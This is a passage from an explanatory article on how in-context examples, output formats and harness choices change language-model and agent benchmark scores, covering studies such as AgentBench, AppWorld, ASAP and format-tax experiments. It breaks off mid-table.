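The models' scores are consistent with this explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 64.1 in web shopping, compared with 61.1 for GPT-4, but it succeeded in 16% of runs in the household game, compared with 78% for GPT-4. A weaker model can apparently perform about as well as a stronger one when the example lays out most of the procedure.

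Liu and colleagues make their remark about the template while comparing Llama 2 with CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code. With 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama scored 43.8 in web shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama 2. In the card game, which had no example, CodeLlama scored 0.0 while Llama 2 scored 26.4. They suggest that training on code makes a model better at following a procedure but may weaken its general reasoning.

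That is plausible, but many card-game runs ended because of an invalid format, so CodeLlama's zero could reflect unreadable moves rather than bad strategy. To measure how much the shopping template contributed, the researchers would have had to rerun web shopping without the example, or with one from a different kind of task.

### How many examples different tasks received

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, used the same procedure to collect training data. They had GPT-4 attempt agent tasks with one complete example run in the prompt, kept the successful attempts and trained Llama 2 models on them. They included the example mainly because of the "stringent requirements for the output format". They write that the example for each task came from its training set, but the terminal tasks had no training set, so their example presumably came from elsewhere.

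When they tested the models, the number of examples varied by task.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Database, digital card game |
| One | Household game, web shopping, knowledge graph, terminal, simulated science experiments, planning without intermediate observations |
| Two | Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), tasks on realistic websites (WebArena) |
| Three | Web browsing (Mind2Web) |

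For a twelfth task, a collection of small computer exercises called MiniWoB++, Zeng and colleagues give the number only as zero or more.

More examples do not necessarily contain more decisions. The three Mind2Web examples contain three in total, while the single spray-bottle run contains six. Each Mind2Web example covers one step on a web page, where the model has to pick the next element to use, given a list of the actions taken so far. In the first, the right answer is to choose "Pickup" from a menu. In the second, none of the elements offered is right, and the model has to select "None of the above" and give no action. In the third, it has to click on a date. A single example could have shown only one of these forms of answer.

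### Choosing a different example for each task

An example seems to convey more than the format. If it conveyed only the format, any successful run in the right layout would work equally well, but ReAct's results in ALFWorld varied widely with the choice of examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* later found that performance was sensitive even to trivial changes in the examples, such as the use of synonyms.

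Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, studied the choice of example directly. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, including ones for email, shopping and payments. In one task, the agent has to request $13 from a friend on the payment app Venmo and attach a note about yesterday's meal. The benchmark checks that the agent made all the required changes and no others.

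Most benchmarks do not include agent runs that solve their training tasks, so Gupta and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce them. GPT-4o attempted the 147 tasks in AppWorld's training and development sets, and the benchmark checked the results. Each successful run went into a pool, from which the harness drew examples for further attempts at the unsolved tasks. The pool eventually held runs for 141 tasks.

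For each test task, the harness then looked for the most similar task in the pool. A small language model converted the description of each task into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two descriptions with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The harness chose the run whose task description was most similar to the test task's and put it in the prompt. It compared only the descriptions because the test task did not have a solution yet.

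The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 168 ordinary test tasks. "Reliably solved" is the share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs. AppWorld's tasks come in groups of three variants, and the next column gives the share of groups in which the agent solved all three.

| Example in the prompt | Solved | Reliably solved | All three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
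| One fixed run, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random run from the pool | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar run | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two runs chosen together | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

The most similar run raised the share of solved tasks by 29 points over no example and by 13.4 points over the handwritten run. The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 16 points, which does not match its results table. In the last row, the harness chose two runs that together covered as much of the task description as possible. Compared with the handwritten run, this pair raised the share of reliably solved tasks by 20.8 points and the share of groups with all three variants solved by 23.2 points.

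The prompt described the required JSON layout in every condition, including the one without an example. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often the harness failed to parse a reply, so it is unclear how much of the first gain, from 35.1% to 50.6%, came from better formatting.

The difference between a random run and the most similar one is easier to interpret, because both were GPT-4o's own runs in the same layout and so conveyed the same format. Using the most similar run instead of a random one raised the share of solved tasks by 5.1 points and the share of reliably solved tasks by 13.6. The first gain amounts to only about nine tasks and may be partly due to chance, but the second is harder to attribute to chance.

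The agent is supposed to look up the documentation for an app's function before calling it, but the prompt makes an exception for functions whose documentation appears in the example. A run that solved a similar task often includes the documentation that the new task requires, so the agent can skip the search. This is probably one reason why agents with examples needed fewer steps.

Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 417 harder tasks with apps that did not appear in any run in the pool. On these tasks, the two selected runs beat the handwritten one by 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 on the ordinary tasks. Both sets required the same format, so most of the advantage on the ordinary tasks seems to have come from the resemblance between the examples and the tasks, although the harder tasks differed in other ways too.

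With this kind of selection, a score measures the combined performance of a model, a library of solved tasks and a method for searching that library. This is reasonable to measure if the finished product will have such a library, but the score is not comparable with one from a test that uses the same example for every task.

Gupta and colleagues compared GPT-4o with agents from an earlier study, which had trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, on AppWorld in 11 different ways. GPT-4o solved more of the ordinary tasks than two of the 11 trained agents when given the handwritten example, and it outperformed ten of them when given two selected runs.

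The library can also contain runs by a stronger model. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini received selected GPT-4o runs and fragments of them, it solved 14.3 percentage points more tasks than with the handwritten example. Its score partly reflected what GPT-4o had worked out.

Long examples are expensive because the harness resends them at every step. Each additional example run added on the order of 100,000 tokens per task, which corresponds to a run of roughly 7,700 tokens for an agent that takes 13 steps. Using two example runs instead of one increased the average cost per task by 40%.

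Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried showing fragments. After each step, the harness compared the agent's latest thought with the thoughts in the pool. It then appended at most two matching steps to the prompt, each with the step that had followed it, and removed them after the next decision. The fragments added little overhead and generally helped, but when they were added to the two selected runs, the share of solved tasks stayed at 65.8%.

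### When the compared models receive different numbers of examples

Papers about training agents often compare a model fine-tuned on a benchmark's training tasks with models that weren't. The fine-tuned model has already learned the format from those tasks, while the others can get it only from the prompt. To account for this, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, tested the fine-tuned agents without an example and the other models with one. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat partly on runs in which a stronger model had pointed out and corrected mistakes.

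When Chen and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned agent an example, it did worse, so leaving the example out did not put it at a disadvantage. Its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.618 to 0.405 in web shopping, from 0.719 to 0.674 in unseen ALFWorld rooms and from 0.660 to 0.551 in unseen science experiments.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the example took up too much of the model's short context window and may have differed too much from the actual task. The layout of the training data could also have contributed. If the training runs started directly with the task, as the paper's notation suggests, a prompt that began with an example would have differed from what the agent was trained on.

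The main results therefore show the fine-tuned agent under the better of its two conditions. The same may be true of the other models, but Chen and colleagues did not publish those models' results without an example.

"One-shot" can also refer to very different tests. With one example, GPT-4 succeeded in 78% of household games in AgentBench, but in Chen and colleagues' table it scores 0.429 in familiar ALFWorld rooms and 0.381 in unseen ones. AgentBench used an example from the right category, a smaller set of 50 games and a harness that replaced unreadable replies with the nearest valid action. The GPT-4 version may also have been different. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but together they determine whether GPT-4 looks better than the fine-tuned agent, whose score of 0.719 is almost twice GPT-4's in Chen and colleagues' table but lower than GPT-4's in AgentBench.

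Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, instead put one example in the prompt for every method, fine-tuned or not. Their best agent, also based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, succeeded in 76.1% of unseen ALFWorld games. Their figures for GPT-4 (42.9% and 38.1%) and GPT-3.5-Turbo match those in Chen and colleagues' table, so both teams probably copied them from an earlier source instead of running the models again.

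Giving every model one example may not be fair. If an example generally worsens the performance of fine-tuned agents, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agent, then Wang and colleagues may have underestimated theirs. Testing every model with and without the example, and publishing both results and the example, would be more informative.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

GPT-4 and GPT-4o came before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Worked examples can make these newer models perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five open reasoning models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When the prompt included relevant solved problems with their full reasoning, the models did worse than with no examples. Two of the five were trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1,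 a larger model, and the examples were in the same style, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain their drop.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) proposes two explanations for such losses: long prompts make reasoning less accurate, and examples can distract a model from the question. In one experiment, a set of unusually long examples lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered to about 68% when the researchers removed enough of them to match the total length of a set of shorter examples. Even good material lowered performance below the baseline when there was too much of it.

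An agent's demonstration is often a whole run, so length should be a concern there too. However, these experiments used single questions, where the answer format needs little explanation. They measured the harm that examples can do to reasoning, but could show little of the benefit AgentBench sought from examples, which was to make actions readable.

Experiments with recent agents have had mixed results. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studied games in which agents must make compatible choices without having practiced together (hence "zero-shot"). The researchers showed the agents successful runs from three other games, one of which had a very similar payoff structure. The agents did much worse with these examples than with an explicit statement of the principles behind successful coordination, and the sample was too small to show whether the examples helped at all. This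 was also a harder test of demonstrations than AgentBench's, because the agents had to infer a principle from one game and apply it in another.

A current model can still improve greatly when given an example of the task itself. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot with two grippers. In one task, the robot had to stand a frame upright against a pen holder. It succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts without an example and in 13 of 20 with an annotated demonstration. The agent could already issue commands without the demonstration, since it could reach the frame and push it around. The demonstration changed its technique, raising the number of attempts in which it held and moved the frame with both grippers from 1 to 17.

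In a second task, the robot had to install a gear between two others. Without a demonstration, the agent picked up the gear but left it outside the assembly area. With one, it brought the gear to the right place and lowered it, but succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts, the same number as without the demonstration.

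## Testing base models that were never taught the format

Developers test base models as agents because post-training is expensive, and they must first choose which checkpoint (a version of the model saved at one point in training) to post-train. The prompt has to teach a base model anything about the action format that it didn't learn in pretraining. If a good checkpoint scores zero because its actions are unreadable, developers may discard it.

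In October 2026, Qin and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a method called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). It changes the harness so that a base model can work through whole tasks without any change to its weights.

### How a base model breaks a harness

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from software projects. The agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) gave six base models only the task description. Five solved no tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because it had seen more text in the format of agent runs, not because it was better at programming.

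A base model continues whatever text it receives, so when given a transcript, it may write the other speaker's lines too. Yu and colleagues gave one base model a transcript that ended with a label announcing a tool call. In 47.9% of cases the model continued in prose, and in more than half of those it invented a tool result or a message from the user. Adding an instruction to make exactly one edit did not solve the problem, and most of the replies that still failed to parse just repeated the instruction.

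Writing the opening characters of the action into the prompt helped more, because the model's first token was then already inside a tool call. In a small trial, this raised the parse rate from 27% to 50% and the share of replies that edited the code from 10% to 27%. In a separate trial, letting the model write a short plan first lowered the parse rate from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue.

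### A log to continue

ASAP presents the whole run as a log, with no system prompt or chat template. Each step begins with a Markdown heading, and the model writes its thoughts freely below it. The command goes between one pair of XML tags and the environment's output between another. Qin and colleagues chose this layout because it resembles the terminal session logs common in pretraining text. The harness stops the model as soon as it closes the command tag, so the model can't invent the output. A run can last up to 30 steps.

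Each base model starts with a log that already contains the first three steps of a run on the same task by one of three post-trained models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7. All base models receive the same three steps for a given task. These steps serve as a demonstration, but they come from the test task itself, whereas the demonstrations in AgentBench came from a training set.

The harness also gives two kinds of hint, each at most once per run. If the model submits its work without having edited a source file, the harness rejects the submission and returns a message explaining why. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the harness prompts it to try something else. If the model makes either mistake a second time, the run ends.

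Qin and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each task. They ran SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They also used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved in a single run.

| Base model | SWE-bench (SWE-agent) | SWE-bench (OpenHands) | Terminal-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus |
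|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

Base models can do these tasks, at least with help, but the weaker ones do them unreliably. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once in eight runs but none in all eight, while MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 tasks in all eight. Results also depend on the harness. Qwen3.5-9B gained 11 points when it moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B lost 3.

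Even with the hints, MiMo-V2.5 ended 34.67% of its SWE-agent runs with an empty patch, compared with 1.60% for its post-trained version in the ordinary harness. Qin and colleagues varied the format and the prefix in separate experiments but did not vary the hints, so it is unclear how much the hints helped.

### Four formats for the same run

For the format experiment, Qin and colleagues ran two models three times on each of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. They compared four conditions, in which the entire log was in JSON, Markdown, XML, or ASAP's mixture.

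| Format | Qwen3.5-35B, average run | Qwen3.5-35B, at least once in three | MiMo-V2.5, average run | MiMo-V2.5, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 13% | 14.67% | 30% |
| Markdown | 21.67% | 35% | 30.67% | 47% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38% | 38.00% | 52% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 50% | 42.00% | 59% |

Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 13 of 300 runs with JSON and in 99 of 300 with the mixed format. The weights, tasks and harness were the same, so an evaluator who had tried only JSON would have missed most of what the model could do. The format also changes how the model compares with MiMo-V2.5. It looks less than a third as successful with JSON, and almost four fifths as successful with the mixed format.

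Qin and colleagues suggest that base models struggle when the whole interaction has to fit a rigid structure. Code is also awkward to write in JSON because line breaks and quotation marks have to be escaped. But the experiment counts only solved tasks, so some of the JSON failures may have come from readable commands that were worse than the ones the model would have written in a looser format.

### What the borrowed steps contribute

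On the same 100 tasks, Qin and colleagues varied the length of the prefix.

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |

Both models could already work without a prefix once the log had a suitable format. They were also the two strongest of the six on SWE-bench Verified, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that cannot start on their own.

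Qin and colleagues see the prefix mainly as a demonstration of the format, but they acknowledge that it also provides "lightweight task navigation". For example, in its three steps the post-trained model may have listed the project's folders or opened the file with the bug. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps did not contain the fix, and stopped at three because some longer prefixes began to reveal parts of it.

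The table gives some reason to suspect that navigation matters. One step already shows the heading, the tags and where the output appears, so if the prefix conveyed only the format, most of the gain should come with the first step. Instead, the first step added about 4 points for each model, and the next two added another 5 for Qwen3.5-35B and 10 for MiMo-V2.5. This evidence is weak, because a base model may need to see a pattern several times before continuing it reliably, and with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

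Other experiments show that part of someone else's run can help a model with the task itself. In *MOER* (2026), a study of training models to reason, a model was consistently more accurate when it continued an expert's solution than when it started from nothing. Format probably mattered less there than it does in an agent's log. Yu and colleagues gave base models much longer prefixes, which stopped just before the edit that fixed the bug. Nemotron-Nano-Base, which had solved nothing from the task description, then fixed 35.7% of 98 bugs in at least one of 32 attempts. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the format, the extra attempts and the other model's investigation.

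To check whether the choice of prefix mattered, Qin and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, generate a second set of prefixes for the same 100 tasks. Average scores rose by 1 point for Qwen3.5-35B and 2.33 points for MiMo-V2.5, and MiMo-V2.5 stayed ahead. The results therefore don't depend on one particular set of runs. But both sets came from capable models investigating the same bugs and could have led the base model to the right files, so the comparison can't separate help with the format from help with the task.

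Replacing the original three steps with steps from a different project would test whether the benefit comes from the format. The new prefix would have the same length and layout, and would show how to write actions without giving any information about the new bug. If it worked as well as the original, the benefit would come from the format. The harness would have to mark clearly where the old task ends, or a base model might continue it. A further condition could describe in ordinary prose what the original three steps had found, without showing any actions. If that worked as well as the original steps, the benefit would come from the information. Gupta and colleagues used the same logic to compare random and similar runs in AppWorld, and found that resemblance to the task did matter.

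Until someone runs this control, ASAP's scores are best read as the success rate of a base model that takes over from a stronger one. They are still useful for comparing base models, because they all start from the same point. But the models may not benefit equally from the prefix. MiMo-V2.5 led Qwen3.5-35B by 4 points without a prefix and by 9 with a three-step prefix.

### Readable turns and solved tasks

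Qin and colleagues also used ASAP to follow one of their own 30-billion-parameter models through five stages of pretraining. Stage 1 used general text. Stage 2 added better data, including question-and-answer pairs and examples of following instructions, but no agent runs. Stage 3 introduced data resembling agent runs and lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last two stages lengthened them further. They compared 4,000 runs from each checkpoint.

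From the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 2, the share of turns that the harness could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. If turns were independent, the share of 30-turn runs in which the harness could parse every turn would rise from about 3% to about 84%. Yet the stage 2 model solved only 10.15% of the tasks, and almost two thirds of its runs produced no patch that could be applied to the code.

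By the end of stage 3, the model solved 27.30% of the tasks. Its format had little room left to improve, and the changes were in how it approached the tasks. It now ran tests in 65.64% of runs, and the share of runs with a usable patch rose from 36.33% to 63.88%. It also got stuck in repetitive loops much less often. A high parse rate therefore rules out formatting errors as the explanation for a low score, but it doesn't show that the model can do the task.

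The cause of the improvement is less clear, because stage 3 changed both the data and the text length. An agent's log can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues extended the stage 2 model's context window for the test, but the model had never trained on texts that long, so some of its failures may have come from difficulty processing long logs. Training a copy of the model on longer texts without agent data would help separate the two effects.

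### Questions in place of runs

Before ASAP, researchers mostly avoided full agent runs and used less demanding tests to estimate a base model's potential. In *APTBench*, which shares several authors with ASAP, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) called end-to-end tests of base models "not feasible" and instead turned successful runs into questions. For example, a model might see the first steps of a bug fix and either choose the best next plan from a list or write the next command.

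Most prompts in APTBench contain three solved examples to show the answer format, and they end partway through the answer. A multiple-choice prompt, for instance, stops after an opening bracket, so the natural next token is a letter. This removes most of the format problem for multiple-choice questions, but questions that ask for a command are stricter because the reply has to match the recorded command exactly.

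One result suggests that this strictness can hide ability. On the 241 questions that ask for the next command in a bug fix, GLM-4.5 scored 0.00%, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%. Yet under ASAP, GLM-4.5 solved 15.97% of whole SWE-bench tasks with SWE-agent, which requires writing valid commands. The zero is more likely due to a consistent difference in how GLM-4.5 wrote its answers, or to a technical fault, than to a lack of ability.

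Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the official answer was wrong or was not the only right one. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. Despite these flaws, APTBench predicts later performance well. Across ten base models, Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between its software engineering score and the SWE-bench Verified scores of the post-trained versions (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation).

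Yu and colleagues propose measuring the probability a base model assigns to the edit that fixed the bug in another model's run. Their measure agreed better with later performance when they excluded the tool call's boilerplate, such as brackets and field names. Base models often assign this boilerplate a low probability early in a run, before they have seen many examples of it. That low probability is little indication of whether they would recognize a good repair.

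In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted agent scores from 100 questions selected from 19 ordinary benchmarks. They fitted a formula to the results of 13 models, used it to predict the score of a fourteenth, and repeated this for each model. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and a related method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time. The selected questions need not resemble the task. For SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair code from text alone, many came from visual puzzles because these separated the models well.

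All 14 models in PACE were publicly released, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Song and colleagues warn that predictions may get worse for models unlike those used to fit the formula. A base model that can barely answer in the required format would be very unlike those models.

ASAP's logs show how a model's own run goes wrong, which none of these methods does. In the 100-task sample, MiMo-V2.5 submitted an empty patch more often than Qwen3.5-35B, but its non-empty patches were correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3.5-35B.

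### The order after fine-tuning

If ASAP measures something lasting about the base models, its ranking should hold after they have learned the format properly. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent.

| Model | Base model with ASAP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 37.47% |
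| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 19.60% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 18.70% |

The four models ranked in the same order after fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues treat this only as a consistency check, which seems right, since there were just four models and two were nearly tied. The sizes of the gains may be more informative. The two weaker models gained about 12 points and the two stronger ones about 3. Perhaps ASAP had understated the weaker models' ability because they handled the format of an agent's log less well, even with a prefix. The fine-tuning could also have taught them more about repairing code.

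Yu and colleagues ran a similar check with much more training, 16.8 billion tokens. The base versions of Nemotron-Nano and Nemotron-Super had both scored zero when given only the task description. After identical fine-tuning, Nemotron-Nano solved 28.5% of the tasks and Nemotron-Super solved 53.1%.

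## What a format requirement costs when the model stays the same

A format requirement can lower a model's score in two ways. The parser may be unable to read the answer, or the answer may be readable but worse than the one the model would have given in free text. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score is the product of two rates:

score = *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the parse rate and *c* is the share of parsed answers that are correct. Suppose a model scores 80% in free text and 60% in JSON. If *p* is 75% and *c* is still 80%, a better parser could probably recover the whole loss. If *p* is 100% and *c* is 60%, a better parser would not help.

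Qin and colleagues compared log formats only by the number of tasks solved, so they could not separate these effects. Separating them is easier in experiments with single questions, because researchers can regrade the finished answers.

### Early findings and a dispute

Research on format effects began with the layout of the prompt. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) recounts that when Sclar and colleagues changed details of few-shot prompts in 2023 without changing their meaning, accuracy varied by up to 76 points. It also cites later work in which model rankings agreed across prompt templates once a language model graded the answers. Rigid scoring may have caused some of the variation.

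In 2024 Tam and colleagues studied how the format of the answer affects performance. Their most striking result, as cited in *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025), was a drop of 27.3 points on GSM8K when a model had to answer in JSON. The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, published a rebuttal arguing that the prompts for the two conditions were not equivalent. Yuan and colleagues later found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, according to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026). In 2026 researchers responded to these objections by matching the prompts more closely and by testing the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it.

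### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models and four API-only models. The models answered competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), science questions (GPQA Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), first in free text and then in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats were simple, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. The "format tax" is accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format.

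To measure reasoning alone, Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if the format was wrong. This was difficult on MATH-500. Their grading script, for example, rejected "10%" because the answer key had "10", and it made such mistakes more often with formatted replies than with free text. When a language model graded the answers instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent decline in reasoning came from grading errors.

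The table shows each model's accuracy on the three tests, averaged over the formats, with hidden reasoning switched off. For the last two models, constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, was available only for JSON.

| Model | Free text | Change when the prompt requests a format | Change when constrained decoding also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
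| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The first six models have open weights, and all of them lost accuracy. Their average fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and to 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the drop came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from about 56% to 92%, but the models did not get more answers right.

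Lee and colleagues also found 39 significant effects across 72 combinations of open model, test and format. Of these, 36 were already present when the prompt only requested the format. Among the four API models, the request hurt only GPT-5-nano, which they describe as the oldest.

Worked examples did not remove the loss. Lee and colleagues explained the format with a schema, with example answers, or with both. When the open models answered MATH-500 in JSON without constrained decoding, they lost an average of 6.8 points with the schema, 4.8 with the examples and 8.3 with both. Examples lowered scores less than the schema did for four of the six models, so they may be the better choice where one of the two is enough. But the study collected only one reply per question, and its examples showed single answers rather than an agent's run.

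In 71% of cases, a model's formatted reply was shorter than its free-text reply to the same question. Correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed the reply's length the most, which suggests that the models were skipping steps or changing their approach. Occasionally a format helped by changing the model's approach. In 16% of the logic puzzles, Olmo 3.1 32B's free-text reply was a guess without reasoning, and a format with a reasoning field prevented this.

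### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered in free text without being told about a format, then converted its answer in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer, which helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11.

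Some two-call results were better than the free-text baseline; Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, gained about 8 points on GPQA. The second call apparently did more than change the format. The model may have corrected some mistakes or stated its final answer more clearly, so the gain is not an exact measure of how much the format requirement had lowered the score. Two calls also use about twice as many tokens.

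A format can separate reasoning from the answer. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems in which every part of the JSON schema that calls for a judgment begins with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 replies were malformed and needed a second attempt.

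Constrained decoding may even help once the reasoning is done. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested six small Qwen models on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. Each model reasoned freely and then gave its final answer in a separate step. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% when it answered in plain text, 89.6% in JSON and 91.6% in JSON with constrained decoding. The order was the same for the other five models, although some of the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

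### Models that constrained decoding harms most

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about what causes the loss. It tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each and hidden reasoning switched off. Asking for JSON had little effect or helped slightly. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

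The two studies used different problems, and only Qwen3-8B appears in both. Lee and colleagues also found that one model, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly with constrained decoding. Its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points when the API enforced XML, but by less than 3 when the prompt only requested it. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of working out the answer. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

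In the open models Lee and colleagues tested, requesting a format reduced performance more on average than enforcing it did, but the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on a particular model. To find the source of a loss, an evaluator has to test that model with free text, with the format request alone, and with the format enforced.

### Hard problems and long schemas

Fan argues that a format requirement hurts performance more when a model has little spare capacity. A model that finds a problem easy can also handle the format, while one near its limits makes mistakes in its reasoning. The main experiment used 100 problems from MATH-Hard, the hardest level of the MATH collection.

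The JSON prompt required an account of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. It was 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the free-text prompt. Length alone could lower accuracy, so Fan added a detailed prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary text.

| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
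| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. On MATH-Hard, it lowered accuracy by 36 points for Haiku and 28 for GPT-4o-mini. The prose prompt accounts for 8 or 9 points of each drop, so most of the loss came with the format. Fan reports no unreadable answers, so a better parser would not have recovered the lost points.

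A simpler explanation for Haiku's loss, though, is the token limit. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49 of Haiku's 100 JSON replies, and 45 of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, less than 5 points below its free-text score.

GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its JSON replies reached the limit, and a higher limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. In a separate set of runs, letting it reason first and format afterwards raised its score from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to the 59.6% it achieved in free text.

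Longer schemas also lowered scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a single reasoning field and an answer field, 47.1% with separate fields for the steps, and 36.3% with the full schema. GPT-4o's score fell from 58.7% to 17.0% when the schema had an answer field but no reasoning field, because the model had no space to work out the answer.

Sonnet's results are less certain than they appear in the table. When Fan retested it with the full schema, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the experiment's earlier batch. Its scores in the other conditions did not change. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. But the drop occurred only with the most demanding format, so it could also mean that Sonnet sometimes performs worse with that format, which would weaken the claim that strong models handle long schemas without loss.

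### Four ways to collect the same answer

Fan also compared four ways for GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers to the MATH-Hard problems.

| How the model submits its answer | Correct | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
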